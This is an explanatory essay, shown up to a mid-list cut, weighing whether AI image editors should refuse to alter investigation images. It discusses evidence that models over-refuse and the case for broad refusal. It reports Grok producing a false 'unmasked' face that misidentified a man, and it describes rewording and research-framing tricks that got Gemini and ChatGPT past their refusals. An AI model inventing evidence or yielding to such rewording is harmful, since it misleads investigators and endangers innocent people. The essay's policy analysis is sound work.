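# Should AI image editors refuse to alter police releases, CCTV and evidence photos?

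## Investigation images and how AI editors change them

An AI image editor changes a picture according to a written instruction, such as "remove the car". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all include one. People also use these editors on pictures from criminal investigations to try to sharpen a face or see beneath a mask. After the US activist Charlie Kirk was killed in 2025, for example, a widely shared surveillance photo of the shooter was an AI-enhanced version of a grainy image. Cooper and Farid (2026), who study vision and digital forensics, describe its facial features as almost entirely invented. Developers could build editors that refuse such requests.

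### Which pictures count

An *investigation image* is a picture that records facts in a criminal inquiry, or that someone presents as doing so. This includes fakes and mislabelled pictures, since they can mislead an inquiry too.

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a US-based body that writes guidelines for forensic examiners, divides forensic images into two categories in *Image Categories in Forensic Science* (2025). Examination-quality images are for scientific analysis of things like fingerprints and toolmarks, and photographers should take them at the camera's highest resolution, without lossy compression. Documentation images show what evidence looked like or where it was. They include surveillance images, crime scene photos, pictures of seized items and mugshots, and can be ordinary JPEGs. Most investigation images that reach the public are probably documentation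 images, so the file a user uploads tends to have little detail to spare.

Investigation images come from several sources. Police publish an official release, either a still or a clip, so that the public can name somebody, and it often carries the agency's logo. A still from a shop's CCTV or a household's doorbell camera starts with the owner, who may give it to detectives, post it in a neighbourhood group, or both. A bystander frame is a single image from someone's phone video. It is often shaky and can spread online before any officer has seen it. Photos of seized goods show drugs, weapons or cash on a table, and the details that matter are labels, serial numbers and quantities. Only the official release is easy to recognise by sight; a doorbell still of a burglar, for example, looks much like one of a courier.

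Police appeals often describe an investigation as "active", and a rule for AI editors might borrow the word. Some places define it in law. According to the Florida Attorney General, the state's public records law treats investigative information as active while it belongs to a continuing investigation that investigators reasonably and honestly expect to lead to an arrest or prosecution before long, or while it bears directly on a pending prosecution or appeal. A case can therefore stay active for years after an arrest. Arkansas law is vaguer. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Investigatory records*, an investigation there ends once police close the case administratively or a prosecutor decides against charges. Otherwise the end point is unclear. Two opinions from the state's attorney general differ on whether the investigation ends when the case goes to the prosecutor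 or when the trial is complete.

A case can close without any change to the image, so an editor that has only the file and the instruction cannot tell whether the case is still active. Applying a rule limited to active cases would require outside information, such as the date of a police appeal.

The copy that the public sees also differs from the one that police keep as evidence. The *Standard Guide for Forensic Digital Image Management* (2024), a proposed standard from the US forensic standards organisation OSAC, distinguishes several types of image. The primary image is the first recording. An original image is an accurate and complete replica of it, which the agency keeps in its native file format. A working image is a copy for analysis, and a processed image is one that someone has enhanced, restored or otherwise altered. A picture from an outside source counts as an original when the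 agency receives it, so the "original" of a still from a doorbell camera may already be a compressed export. To show later that a file hasn't changed, the agency computes a hash, a number that changes if the file is altered even slightly.

When police prepare a clip for the public, SWGDE's *Considerations for Release of Synopsis Videos for Public Review* (2024) allows them to crop, enlarge and brighten the footage, freeze or slow it, add arrows and a semi-transparent logo, hide details of victims and witnesses, and convert the result to a format that social media platforms accept. It also suggests telling viewers that the clip is meant to gather leads and does not identify anyone on its own. News outlets then rebroadcast the clip, and viewers take screenshots. Each lossy save can remove visual content and metadata (the information about time, place and device that travels with a file), a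 problem that the draft of SWGDE's *Best Practices for Maintaining the Integrity of Imagery* (2024) covers. A screenshot uploaded to an AI editor is therefore several steps removed from the evidence, and the police often hold a better picture.

### How an instruction-guided editor works

The clearest technical accounts concern open-weight models, meaning models whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, and their close relatives. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describe a family of editors from the company Black Forest Labs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Where to Edit*, describe the design that Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit shares with another editor, Step1X-Edit. An edit runs roughly like this:

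1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and rebuilds them, turns the upload into tokens, which are lists of numbers that each describe a small patch. Another encoder turns the instruction into tokens of its own.
2. The program creates a further set of tokens for the output picture and fills it with random noise.
3. A diffusion transformer, the network at the core of the editor, processes all the tokens together and computes a small change to the output tokens. This repeats over a series of steps. The tokens for the upload and the instruction stay fixed throughout.
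4. The autoencoder's decoder turns the finished output tokens into pixels.

In slightly simplified notation, He and colleagues write the repeated step as dZ/dt = v(T, Z, S, t), where Z is the output tokens, T the instruction, S the uploaded source picture and t the position between noise and picture. The network learns the function v in training. Batifol and colleagues train it by mixing a finished picture x with noise ε in varying proportions, z = (1 − t)x + tε, and having it predict ε − x, the direction from picture to noise. An editor starts with pure noise at t = 1 and follows those predictions backwards to reach a picture at t = 0.

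An AI editor samples its result from p(x | y, c), the distribution of pictures x that fit an uploaded image y and an instruction c. Usually many pictures fit, so another run gives a different one. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT remove the mask from a photo of a US senator 100 times, and the faces varied widely in how closely they resembled the senator.

In this design, no pixels pass directly from the upload to the result. The autoencoder alters the picture even when no edit is made. Batifol and colleagues measured their autoencoder's reconstruction quality at 31.1 decibels on 4,096 images, which corresponds to a typical error of about 7 levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The figure for the original Stable Diffusion autoencoder was 25.0 decibels, or about 14 levels. Few people would notice the smaller error in a holiday portrait, but it can matter more when a whole face is a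 few dozen pixels wide.

Larger changes come from the denoising. He and colleagues point out that the standard design does not confine an edit to the region the user had in mind, so the model rebuilds everything, including the parts that should stay the same. In their examples, Qwen-Image-Edit added a subject as instructed but also changed the tone of a person's portrait, and in another picture it removed a subject but moved an elephant. *SR-Edit* (2026) lists the same kinds of drift, including subtle background changes and "identity degradation", where a person ends up looking less like themselves. This last fault is the serious one for an investigation image, because someone who asks only to remove the glare on a car window could get back a driver with a slightly different face.

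A user can mark the region to edit, but a strict boundary can block changes that a believable edit needs, such as a new object's shadow. An instruction also rarely specifies every pixel that may change, as *PromptPack* (2026) observes. Its method therefore lets each pixel be set to modify, permit or keep. Papers that propose a fix have some reason to emphasize the problem, and editors have improved. Batifol and colleagues report that faces survive repeated edits better in Kontext than in competing systems, though even a well-preserved face is an imitation of the recorded pixels.

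It is less certain how far this applies to the most popular closed editors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), OpenAI declined to say whether its Images 2.0 model uses diffusion, generates the picture piece by piece, or combines the two. Any of these designs would generate new pixels.

Unlike an AI editor, a brightness tool applies one fixed rule to every pixel, such as output = a × input + b, so anyone who knows a and b can repeat the operation and get the same picture. A crop tool only deletes the rows and columns outside a rectangle. Both fit the purpose of image processing given in SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines* (2016), which is to change images in a "controlled, predictable, and repeatable manner". Too much brightness still wipes out detail in the light areas, and a crop can cut away context, but neither tool can add a nose that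 the camera missed.

### Three groups of edits

*Conventional enhancement* is a documented, repeatable adjustment of recorded pixels, such as raising the contrast of a dim shop-camera still until a jacket stands out from the wall. Sharpening filters also count, though heavy sharpening is a borderline case. SWGDE cautions that a heavily sharpened picture may no longer represent the scene accurately.

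*Content-adding edits* put in detail that the camera did not record, and *content-removing edits* take out something that it did. The clearest example of adding content is *unmasking*, which means asking a model to show the face beneath a mask or other covering. The editor uses *generative inpainting* to fill the covered region with content that is statistically plausible given the rest of the picture. One demonstration edit for Kontext has the instruction "remove the thing from her face". Applied to a masked suspect, the same operation produces a guess, because the uploaded image contains no record of the covered features. Removing content also adds content, since an editor that takes a knife out of a hand must invent the fingers behind it.

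An invented face can do further harm if someone runs it through face recognition software, which scores how alike two faces are and reports a match when the score is above a threshold. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly matches. The *non-match rate* is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but increases the non-match rate.

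*Protective edits* visibly hide something, usually an identity. The usual case is blurring a bystander's face before posting a clip. The US Department of Justice lists blurring and blacking out parts of the screen among the ways agencies can prepare video for release, and asks them to consider the least obtrusive option. A blur destroys information but shows where it was. Erasing the bystander and filling the space with empty pavement leaves no visible mark, so it counts as a content-removing edit even when the motive is privacy.

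Many real instructions, such as "make this clearer", do not say which kind of edit the user wants. Conventional enhancement raises the contrast and enlarges the picture by interpolation, which computes each new pixel from its recorded neighbours (four in the bilinear method, sixteen in the bicubic). The result may be easier to read, but it has no new detail. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* calls the belief that enlargement increases detail a common misconception. Generative *super-resolution* produces a larger, sharper image from a small or blurred one by drawing on patterns in the model's training pictures, and it adds details, such as eyelashes and skin texture, that were not in the original.

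AI upscaling and bicubic enlargement can add the same number of pixels to an image, but the values of those pixels come from different sources. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* describes a criminal case in which an AI tool multiplied the pixels of a video by roughly 16. The prosecution's expert stressed that the algorithm had generated the vast majority of them. Bicubic enlargement to four times the width and height also gives 16 pixels for every recorded one.

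Even when a user makes a harmless request, such as brightening a still or blurring one face in it, a generative editor may also alter faces that the user did not ask it to change. Developers could avoid this by sending such requests to an ordinary brightness or blur tool.

### Where a safeguard can act

An *edit request* consists of an uploaded image and a written instruction to change it. A safeguard that checks only the instruction has little information to use, because "remove the mask" could apply to a police still or a carnival photo. A safeguard that checks only the image might detect an agency logo or a camera's time stamp, but it would miss many doorbell stills. If it blocked every image it flagged, it would also stop users who want to blur a bystander.

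Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for judging image and instruction together in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, a study of unsafe image editing. They pair safe and unsafe pictures with instructions of neutral, risk-reducing or unsafe intent. They count cropping and "Improve the overall image quality" as neutral, and blurring identifying details as risk-reducing. Sorting by intent fits investigation images badly at one point, because a well-meant request to improve the quality of a suspect's blurred face can still produce a false face. Their 11 risk categories, which include violence, deception and illegal activity, do not include a separate one for evidence.

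These are all *input checks*, which examine the upload and the instruction before the edit. An *output check* examines the edited picture before the user sees it, and could compare it with the upload to find, say, a mouth where there had been a scarf. Marking takes effect once the picture is in circulation. *Provenance metadata* is signed information about a file's origin and edits, usually in a format called C2PA, and a *watermark* is a visible or invisible mark in the picture itself showing that AI made or changed it. Marking doesn't block any edits, and it works only if somebody looks for the mark. A developer can combine all of these methods. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes such a combination for general policy violations and AI labelling.

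Any check that can block requests will sometimes block one that the policy was meant to allow. This is called a *wrongful refusal*, an over-refusal or a false positive. Developers therefore have to decide whether an editor should ever refuse to alter investigation images and, if so, whether it should refuse every edit, all edits that add or remove content, or only a narrower set such as unmasking.

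## Four views on what an AI editor should do

Developers have four main options for investigation images:

- *Broad refusal*: the editor refuses every edit to an apparent investigation image unless the edit is protective, such as blurring a bystander.
- *Selective refusal*: the editor refuses edits that add or remove content bearing on who someone is or what happened, and allows the rest.
- *Warn and mark*: the editor makes the edit, tells the user why the result is unreliable and marks it as AI-made.
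- *No special rule*: the editor treats these pictures like any others, and posting platforms, police, courts and general law deal with misuse.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal in exactly one of these forms. People who write about altered crime pictures mostly address whoever makes or shares them. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) addresses the makers in its title. A masked agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, and social media users asked AI tools to unmask him. *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026), from the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, advises people who share images. Free-expression groups write about chatbots and deepfake laws. Cooper and Farid, who tested unmasking, conclude that it is unsuitable for identifying people, but they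 don't ask developers to refuse it. Their finding could support a refusal or a warning.

### Broad refusal

The best argument for broad refusal is that a generative editor rebuilds the whole picture, so a small request can produce larger changes. After the Charlie Kirk shooting, FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* pointed out that one altered photo showed a watch on the man's wrist that appears in none of the FBI's pictures. Another showed black shoelaces where the FBI photo seems to show white ones. The users probably just wanted a clearer picture, but someone deciding whether to phone in a tip might look for the watch. A rule that covered only faces would have allowed it.

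Broad refusal is also harder to evade by rewording a request, because it depends mainly on the picture. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a Guardian test in which Google's Gemini refused to remove a woman's hijab, citing consent, but then showed her with uncovered hair when the reporter asked it to make her look more "western". Users could still try to get around a broad refusal by cropping out a police logo, so the editor would need other ways to recognise the image.

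Developers have blocked whole subjects before. According to NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, the image generator Midjourney blocked all requests for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump ahead of the 2024 US election. The rule was crude but easy to state, and it applied at a time when a fake could do unusual damage, as one could during an active manhunt.

Supporters can add that users lose little, because the police often hold a better copy and users can brighten an image on any phone. *Computer, Enhance*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age about the 2026 disappearance of Nancy Guthrie in Arizona, asks readers to leave crime footage unaltered and send it to police or journalists.

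Some people in policing come close to this position. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief who heads the Future Policing Institute, told FOX 13 News that people who clean up suspect photos to help are doing the opposite and should stop. In Canada, CJWW reported that the Saskatchewan RCMP asked the public to stop sharing an AI image that someone had made from a police sketch. *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* (Weston, 2026) describes an agency that went further, giving up AI enhancement of suspect photos after taking down an altered picture of its own. But these are requests to the public and a rule for one agency's staff, not guidance for developers on what to block.

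Broad refusal would take away a tool that other police use. FOX 5 DC's *Police use AI to highlight clothing of suspect* describes how officers in Leesburg, Virginia, had ChatGPT produce a clearer image of a robbery suspect's sweatshirt. They cropped out the face and said the picture would not serve as evidence. Broad refusal would also block a defence lawyer's request to lighten a dark doorway. How much the Leesburg police would lose depends on whether ChatGPT reproduced the actual sweatshirt or invented a different one.

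The exception for protective edits also needs a limit. The human rights researchers anlen and Ivens (2026), in *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?*, warn that a blur may leave enough information for software to reconstruct a face. The experts they consulted recommended solid blocks of colour. They also suggested a more experimental method of replacing the face with an AI-generated one and then blurring that. When anlen and Ivens tried this on footage of a child crying in an ambulance, the result looked like an older man screaming in pain. The edit made the child safer but misrepresented the event, and anlen and Ivens worry that such edits could undermine the integrity of human rights evidence. A developer could set a simple rule that allows blurs and solid blocks but refuses synthetic faces, though this would deny the method to the people with perhaps the best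 reason to use it.

### Selective refusal

Selective refusal targets the harmful edits, which are those that invent or delete content. *Computer, Enhance* makes much the same distinction between sharpening existing detail and creating new detail, although it does so to educate users. The approach also fits what OpenAI has said about refusals in general. Jang (2025), *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, describes a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise focus on real-world harm. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, was writing about public figures, offensive content and hate symbols, and did not mention crime photos. But inventing a face that leads strangers to an innocent man's home plainly causes real-world harm, while brightening a photo of a car park does not.

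Unmasking a face can implicate an innocent person if the result is wrong, or expose someone who had good reason to hide, such as a witness, if it is right. Even a partial success matters. When anlen and Ivens ran a published photo of two children with blurred faces through commercial "refocusing" tools, they got a plausible face, which they say reduced the children's anonymity by suggesting age, gender and ethnicity.

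Better models would therefore change the case for refusal without eliminating it. Accurate reconstruction would make unmasking more dangerous for witnesses and bystanders but more useful for finding a masked robber. Someone who supports selective refusal only because the reconstructed faces are false should be ready to drop it for suspects if the faces became reliably accurate, but someone who supports it on grounds of consent, the reason given in Gemini's first answer about the hijab, could still support it.

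Deciding which content bears on identity or facts is hard, because nobody knows early in an inquiry which details will matter. The Leesburg sweatshirt did, since police hoped somebody would recognise it. Objects can matter too. New Zealand police admitted using AI on a photo of recovered property, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook*. An invented scratch on a stolen guitar, for example, could stop its owner from claiming it.

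A cautious developer could presume that every generated change to a realistic investigation image matters. Its editor would then allow only conventional enhancement, protective edits and obvious fiction. Selective refusal would differ from broad refusal mainly by offering conventional brightness or crop tools and allowing parody.

### Warn and mark

A picture of a fabricated suspect does harm mainly because people believe it. If a warning can correct that belief, the edit can stay available to people who want it for purposes other than deceiving people.

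Many users who ask for a clearer face seem to mean well. *Computer, Enhance* calls the trouble "a literacy problem", in which people have learned from television that a detective can enhance anything. A warning reaches them just as they make this mistake. A refusal can include the same explanation, but a user who is refused may try another editor that gives no explanation.

Police also have some reason to want realistic pictures. Bonasera, an official quoted in Police1, said an AI picture based on a sketch drew far more public engagement than a sketch normally does: "It's making people look." He acknowledged that a photorealistic image might make the police seem more certain than they are. A prominent label could make the uncertainty clear while keeping the public's attention.

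Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that develops practices for AI companies and media organisations, has published a case study by Stanford researchers on visible labels for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The researchers say this material should always carry a direct and prominent label, and they also examine where such labels may not work. Crime photos are only loosely comparable, but labels ought to do more good there, provided that people see and understand them. An image showing a false suspect does harm mostly by deceiving people, whereas abuse images do harm even when nobody mistakes them for photographs.

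The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, posted an altered picture of the Kirk suspect and later added a disclaimer, according to FOX 13 News. The post had more than 1,000 shares, and the office declined to take it down. The disclaimer said that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced and might distort glasses and shirt decals and make skin look waxy. A reader could easily conclude from this that the face was mostly right. "AI-enhanced" is a poor label for a face that AI made up, because it sounds like an improvement.

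A user who fully accepts the warning that the face under the mask is a guess has little reason to want the image for identification. The value of keeping the edit available therefore depends on other uses, such as parody, teaching and research, and on the hope that a rough guess may still help somebody recognise the suspect.

### No special rule

Someone who edits a picture and keeps it private accuses nobody. The trouble starts when they post it with a name or a claim. The platform then has access to the caption, the audience and the complaints, which the AI editor does not. In CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026), Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat places responsibility largely on social media platforms. He was talking about how they label AI content, and the article doesn't report any view from him on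 what an AI editor should refuse.

Two researchers from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, argue more broadly that strict controls suit social media, which distributes content to the public, better than tools that produce it for one user (*AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output*, Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2024).

Another advantage of general law is that it doesn't depend on the software. The US free-speech organisation FIRE argues that laws on defamation, fraud, forgery and false light (publicity that gives a misleading and offensive impression of someone) already cover harmful deception, whatever the technology. Coleman (2026) made the same case on FIRE's behalf in testimony to Kentucky legislators, and added consumer protection and civil rights statutes. Reason Foundation's *Deepfakes, AI, and existing laws* also favours libel and slander law over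 new restrictions. None of these three sources discusses a masked suspect, but the reasoning carries over fairly well, because a false accusation is no better when the picture is drawn by hand.

The obvious weakness of relying on the law is that it acts late. Internet users mistook Steve Grove, a newspaper publisher, for the agent who shot Good, and were already targeting him when court documents pointed to someone else. A lawsuit might compensate a person in his position much later, if he could identify the posters. The law also offers little to detectives who spend a night on false tips.

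The editor and the platform can also belong to the same company, in which case leaving the matter to the platform means leaving it to the company that made the image. NPR (2026) reported that the false face of the agent appeared to come from Grok, which answered requests from X users to "unmask" him. Grok and X belong to the same business, and Grok can publish its pictures as replies on X.

### One still and six requests

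In a fictional example, police post a CCTV still from a petrol station robbery. A person in a cloth mask stands at the counter with one empty hand in view, and a customer waits behind. The picture is dark, the suspect's face is about 40 pixels wide and the police logo is in the corner. The table assumes that the editor recognises the still as an investigation image and that the company's general rules, such as those on harassment, still apply.

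| Request | Broad refusal | Selective refusal | Warn and mark | No special rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten it | Refuse | Allow, with an ordinary brightness tool | Allow; mark the result if a generative model made it | Allow |
| Sharpen the face | Refuse | Allow a mild conventional filter; refuse generated detail | Allow, warn that the features may be invented, and mark | Allow |
| Remove the mask | Refuse | Refuse | Allow, warn that the face is a guess, and mark | Allow |
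| Blur the bystander | Allow | Allow | Allow; mark the result if a generative model made it | Allow |
| Put a weapon in the hand | Refuse | Refuse | Allow, warn about deception, and mark | Allow unless a general rule forbids it |
| Make a parody poster | Refuse | Allow if it is plainly not a record of the event | Allow and mark | Allow unless a general rule forbids it |

Broad refusal and no special rule lead to the same result only for blurring the bystander. Under all four policies, an ordinary blur tool is a safer way to do that than an AI editor.

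Sharpening is the most difficult request because the editor could use either a conventional filter or generative super-resolution. If the face is only 40 pixels across, a conventional filter won't produce the portrait the user had in mind. Generative super-resolution will, but only by inventing much of it. Under selective refusal, the editor applies the conventional filter and, ideally, explains in a sentence that the camera recorded no more detail.

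Hardly anyone would want warn and mark without exceptions, as the weapon example shows. If police had released the still to find a robber, adding a realistic gun to the empty hand could make viewers think a theft was an armed attack, and few developers would be comfortable producing that image even with a caution attached. But developers who refuse such falsifications have adopted selective refusal with a shorter list of banned edits. The remaining disagreement is about whether that list should include unmasking and face sharpening.

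### User autonomy, satire and newsgathering

The general case for autonomy is that developers are bad at guessing what people need. Jang writes that AI lab employees should not decide what others may create, and that people should not have to justify small everyday benefits against hypothetical worst cases. She points out that broad restrictions feel safe to the people who set them, because nobody sees the useful things that never get made.

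Vague rules add to the problem. The Future of Free Speech reviewed six leading AI systems in February 2024 and found rules so broad and vague that they often led to undue restrictions, according to its report *That Violates My Policies* (2025). Some models had become more open by April 2025. A rule against altering any "apparent investigation image" could easily become another such rule, because almost any street scene might turn out to show a crime.

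This is more serious for political pictures. A bystander's video of a police shooting is an investigation image, but citizens also use it as evidence to hold the state to account. *An Export We Don't Want*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports that AI models refused 34% of requests for politically critical material about countries with restrictive speech laws, against 14% for permissive ones. The models often gave inconsistent reasons. The study concerns text, so for images it is only a warning that refusals can come to favour governments. If an agency's logo triggered broad refusal, officials could limit what people do with a picture by releasing it themselves. However, people can still show the picture, share it and criticise what it shows when an editor refuses to alter it.

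Activists make the most direct claim for a right to unmask. In *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?*, Ng interviewed Dominick Skinner, who runs a project that names ICE officials. His group uses AI to generate a likely face when at least 35% of the real one is visible, and volunteers then put that face into reverse image search engines such as PimEyes. Skinner says they have identified at least 20 masked officials this way, and he defends the practice as public accountability. He estimates that about 60% of the results lead to the wrong person before volunteers check them further. The project's usefulness therefore depends heavily on that check, and most people who ask a chatbot to remove a mask have no similar safeguard.

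One can share Skinner's aim without supporting his method. Senator Gary Peters, who co-sponsored a bill requiring ICE officials to identify themselves, has serious concerns about either side using facial recognition, an aide told Ng. Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To ‘Identify’ ICE Officers* harshly criticizes masked agents but does not endorse unmasking them with AI. If officers had to wear a name or number, people could identify the right one without guessing at anyone's face.

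FIRE warns that governments can push AI developers into suppressing lawful material, and elsewhere it defends the right to criticise government by citing a California law that a judge blocked two weeks after it took effect. Both arguments concern what the state may do, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution does not stop a private company from declining to draw a face. People can still object that a few large companies have too much influence over what the public can make, but that is a policy argument, and it has to be weighed against the interests of the person whose face appears in the image.

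Satire is a good reason not to refuse everything. A cartoon poster that gives the robber a clown nose will not lead anyone to the wrong person. The editor should judge a request by how the result looks, since anyone can claim to be joking. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that the White House altered an arrest photo of the Minnesota activist Nekima Levy Armstrong so that she appeared to be sobbing. The outlet's analysis indicated that the White House had used Google's AI tools. A requirement that parody be visibly unreal would have stopped such an edit, while an exception for self-declared humour or for official users could have let it through. Some biting satire depends on realism, and selective refusal would prevent people from making it with investigation images.

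Journalists usually have little need to make the altered picture themselves. NPR could publish the real and "unmasked" images of the ICE agent side by side to show the manipulation because the false one was already in circulation. Researchers have a stronger case for using these tools. Cooper and Farid had to ask commercial editors for reconstructed faces to measure how bad the reconstructions were, and they told the models that the request was for academic research. Their photos were not crime pictures, but a similar test on real police stills would run into either form of refusal. A developer could give vetted researchers separate access, which would be more reliable than trusting anyone who says a request is for academic research.

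### Who answers for the invented face

The best argument against leaving everything to platforms and courts is that the provider's own product adds the guesswork to the picture. When someone uses an AI editor to unmask a suspect, the user supplies a covered face and a few words, and the company's model guesses the nose, mouth and jaw. A social media platform that hosts a false picture is in a different position, because the falsehood came from a user.

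Even people who are wary of speech restrictions accept part of this view. Kazaryan, writing for The Future of Free Speech, says that liability depends on who created or shared the content and that platforms may be responsible for what their own AI tools generate. Companies also have considerable control over what their tools produce. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* points to their choice of training data and to the system prompt, standing instructions that can tell a model which tasks to refuse. That article is about sexualised images, but the same controls apply to masks. Some providers also check outputs, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes.

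The usual reply compares an editor to Photoshop, whose maker is not responsible for every forgery made with it. A newer comparison is with phone cameras. WBUR's *Does a picture prove anything anymore?* (2025) discusses phones that let owners erase people from a photo with a tap. The user decides to make the picture and then to present it as the suspect. This reply is strongest when the user asks the editor to put a weapon in someone's hand. The user has then asked for a falsehood and gotten it, so most of the blame is theirs, even if the provider should also have refused.

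That argument is much weaker when a user asks the editor to "sharpen the face". This user wants an accurate face and believes the editor can produce one. If the developer returns a stranger's features without saying so, it has misled its customer, who may then mislead others in good faith. A developer that screens only for malicious instructions would miss the requests it is most responsible for.

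A provider might meet its responsibility without refusing, by giving a clear warning or supplying the conventional filter instead. But that responsibility makes it hard to defend editing the image without comment, so it counts more against having no special rule than against the other options. Scale also matters. According to Lawfare's account of Grok's sexualised images, researchers had expected such misuse to stay mostly with open-source models and in private channels. A popular editor attached to a social network gives the same ability to many more people.

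### Where the views disagree on the facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much an innocent stranger's safety should weigh against a user's freedom. Much of it depends on six questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. How much of a hidden or blurred face can AI recover? If reconstructions were usually accurate, the case for refusing to unmask suspects would lose its main support, though the privacy of witnesses would remain a reason.
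2. How often do altered pictures harm people or waste police time, and which edits are to blame? Broad refusal needs evidence of damage from details such as clothing and objects as well as faces. No special rule needs the damage to be rare, or at least easy to repair after posting.
3. Do investigators have a sound use for generated detail? If a made-up picture can properly produce leads, a total ban costs more. If conventional enhancement does the job, selective refusal takes little away from them.
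4. Can a safeguard recognise investigation images and tell a harmful edit from a harmless one? Both kinds of refusal rely on the first ability, and selective refusal also needs the second.
5. How many legitimate users would a refusal stop, and could they easily get what they need elsewhere? A lawyer who has to brighten a still in another program loses a minute. A human rights group that cannot hide a witness may lose a great deal more.
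6. Do warnings and marks reach the people who later see the picture, and do users who meet a refusal just switch to an unrestricted tool? Warn and mark depends on the first of these. If nearly everyone switches, neither kind of refusal would prevent much harm.

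## What providers' rules and safeguards cover today

A company that offers an AI editor can prohibit certain uses in its usage policy and build in safeguards that automatically block some requests. A user can break a rule that no software enforces, or meet a refusal that no published rule explains. OpenAI publishes both its policy and test results for its safeguards. For Grok, Gemini, Meta AI and Midjourney, tests by outsiders show how the tools behave but don't establish what their makers' written rules are.

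### OpenAI's rules for users

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Several of its general rules cover some edits to evidence, CCTV and police images, though it has no category for such images. Users may not use OpenAI's services to deceive, impersonate, harass or defame others, or to compromise their privacy. They also may not use someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity".

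The likeness rule comes closest to covering investigation images, but it fits unmasking awkwardly. When an editor removes a robber's mask and makes up a face, the clothes and build are still the robber's, but the face is nobody's or, by chance, a stranger's. The stranger never consented, but the user didn't ask for his likeness and may not know he exists. A lawyer could probably stretch the rule to cover this case, but an automated safeguard is less likely to do so.

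The rule on deceit depends on what the user intends. It covers someone who adds a gun to an empty hand and posts the picture as real, but on an ordinary reading it doesn't cover someone who sincerely asks for a clearer face. Pictures of objects are even less protected because they show nobody's likeness. An invented scratch on a photo of a stolen guitar would break no rule unless the user meant to mislead people.

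OpenAI is stricter with the police. Law enforcement uses now need its review and approval, which it grants case by case for a specific partner and purpose. The officers in Leesburg who had ChatGPT produce a clearer image of a sweatshirt would presumably need that approval today. The rule depends on the user, not the picture, so a detective has to apply for permission to edit a CCTV still, while a neighbour with the same still and no forensic training apparently does not.

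The policy, read strictly, might also rule out a study like Cooper and Farid's. OpenAI generally permits research and model evaluation, but it forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get around its safeguards. It can grant exceptions here too, but if researchers need the company's permission to test its editor, the public will learn less about how the editor handles these pictures.

### The 2025 rule on consent

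OpenAI once had a much broader rule. Its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (last updated 22 July 2025) told users of ChatGPT and the video generator Sora that they could not edit pictures of any real individual "without their explicit consent". Read literally, this already barred editing a suspect's photo, since a fugitive is unlikely to consent.

The rule had no exception for brightening a picture or blurring a bystander, so it was stricter than broad refusal. It also applied to ordinary photos, such as a holiday snap with strangers in the background. The table shows how the rule and the current usage policies apply to the six requests about the still from the petrol station, assuming that the user is a member of the public and that nobody in the picture has consented.

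| Request | July 2025 guidance, read literally | November 2026 usage policies |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten it | Barred | Allowed |
| Sharpen the face | Barred | Unclear; a realistic invented face could confuse authenticity |
| Remove the mask | Barred | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Blur the bystander | Barred | Allowed |
| Put a weapon in the hand | Barred | Barred, at least if the result looks real |
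| Make a parody poster | Barred | Allowed if nobody could take it for a record of the event |

It is unclear whether the 2025 guidance still applies. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's index of its rules, *Terms & policies*, did not list it, though it did list a similar guide for Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Sora, one of the two products the guidance covered, had shut down on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Even if the guidance does still apply, OpenAI presented it as tips for complying with its usage policies, so the narrower wording of the current policies probably takes precedence where the two differ.

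OpenAI does not seem to have enforced the rule by blocking every edit. In Cooper and Farid's tests, for example, ChatGPT unmasked a senator. Software can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, so a company that wants consent has to ask for it. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, Sora users who uploaded photos of people had to attest that those people had agreed. Requiring the same attestation for a wanted man's picture would stop honest users, including those who only want to brighten the image, and let through anyone prepared to lie.

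### The layers in ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI describes its safeguards in the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks and how the company tested for them.) The card covers two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and describes these checks:

1. Before a request reaches the image model, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policy and refuses it if it finds a violation.
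2. A separate monitor, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines all the text and images that go into the image tool. If any input violates policy, the monitor stops the edit.
3. The system analyses the uploaded image and the instruction in combination, to find malicious edits.
4. The monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it, and withholds it if it violates policy.

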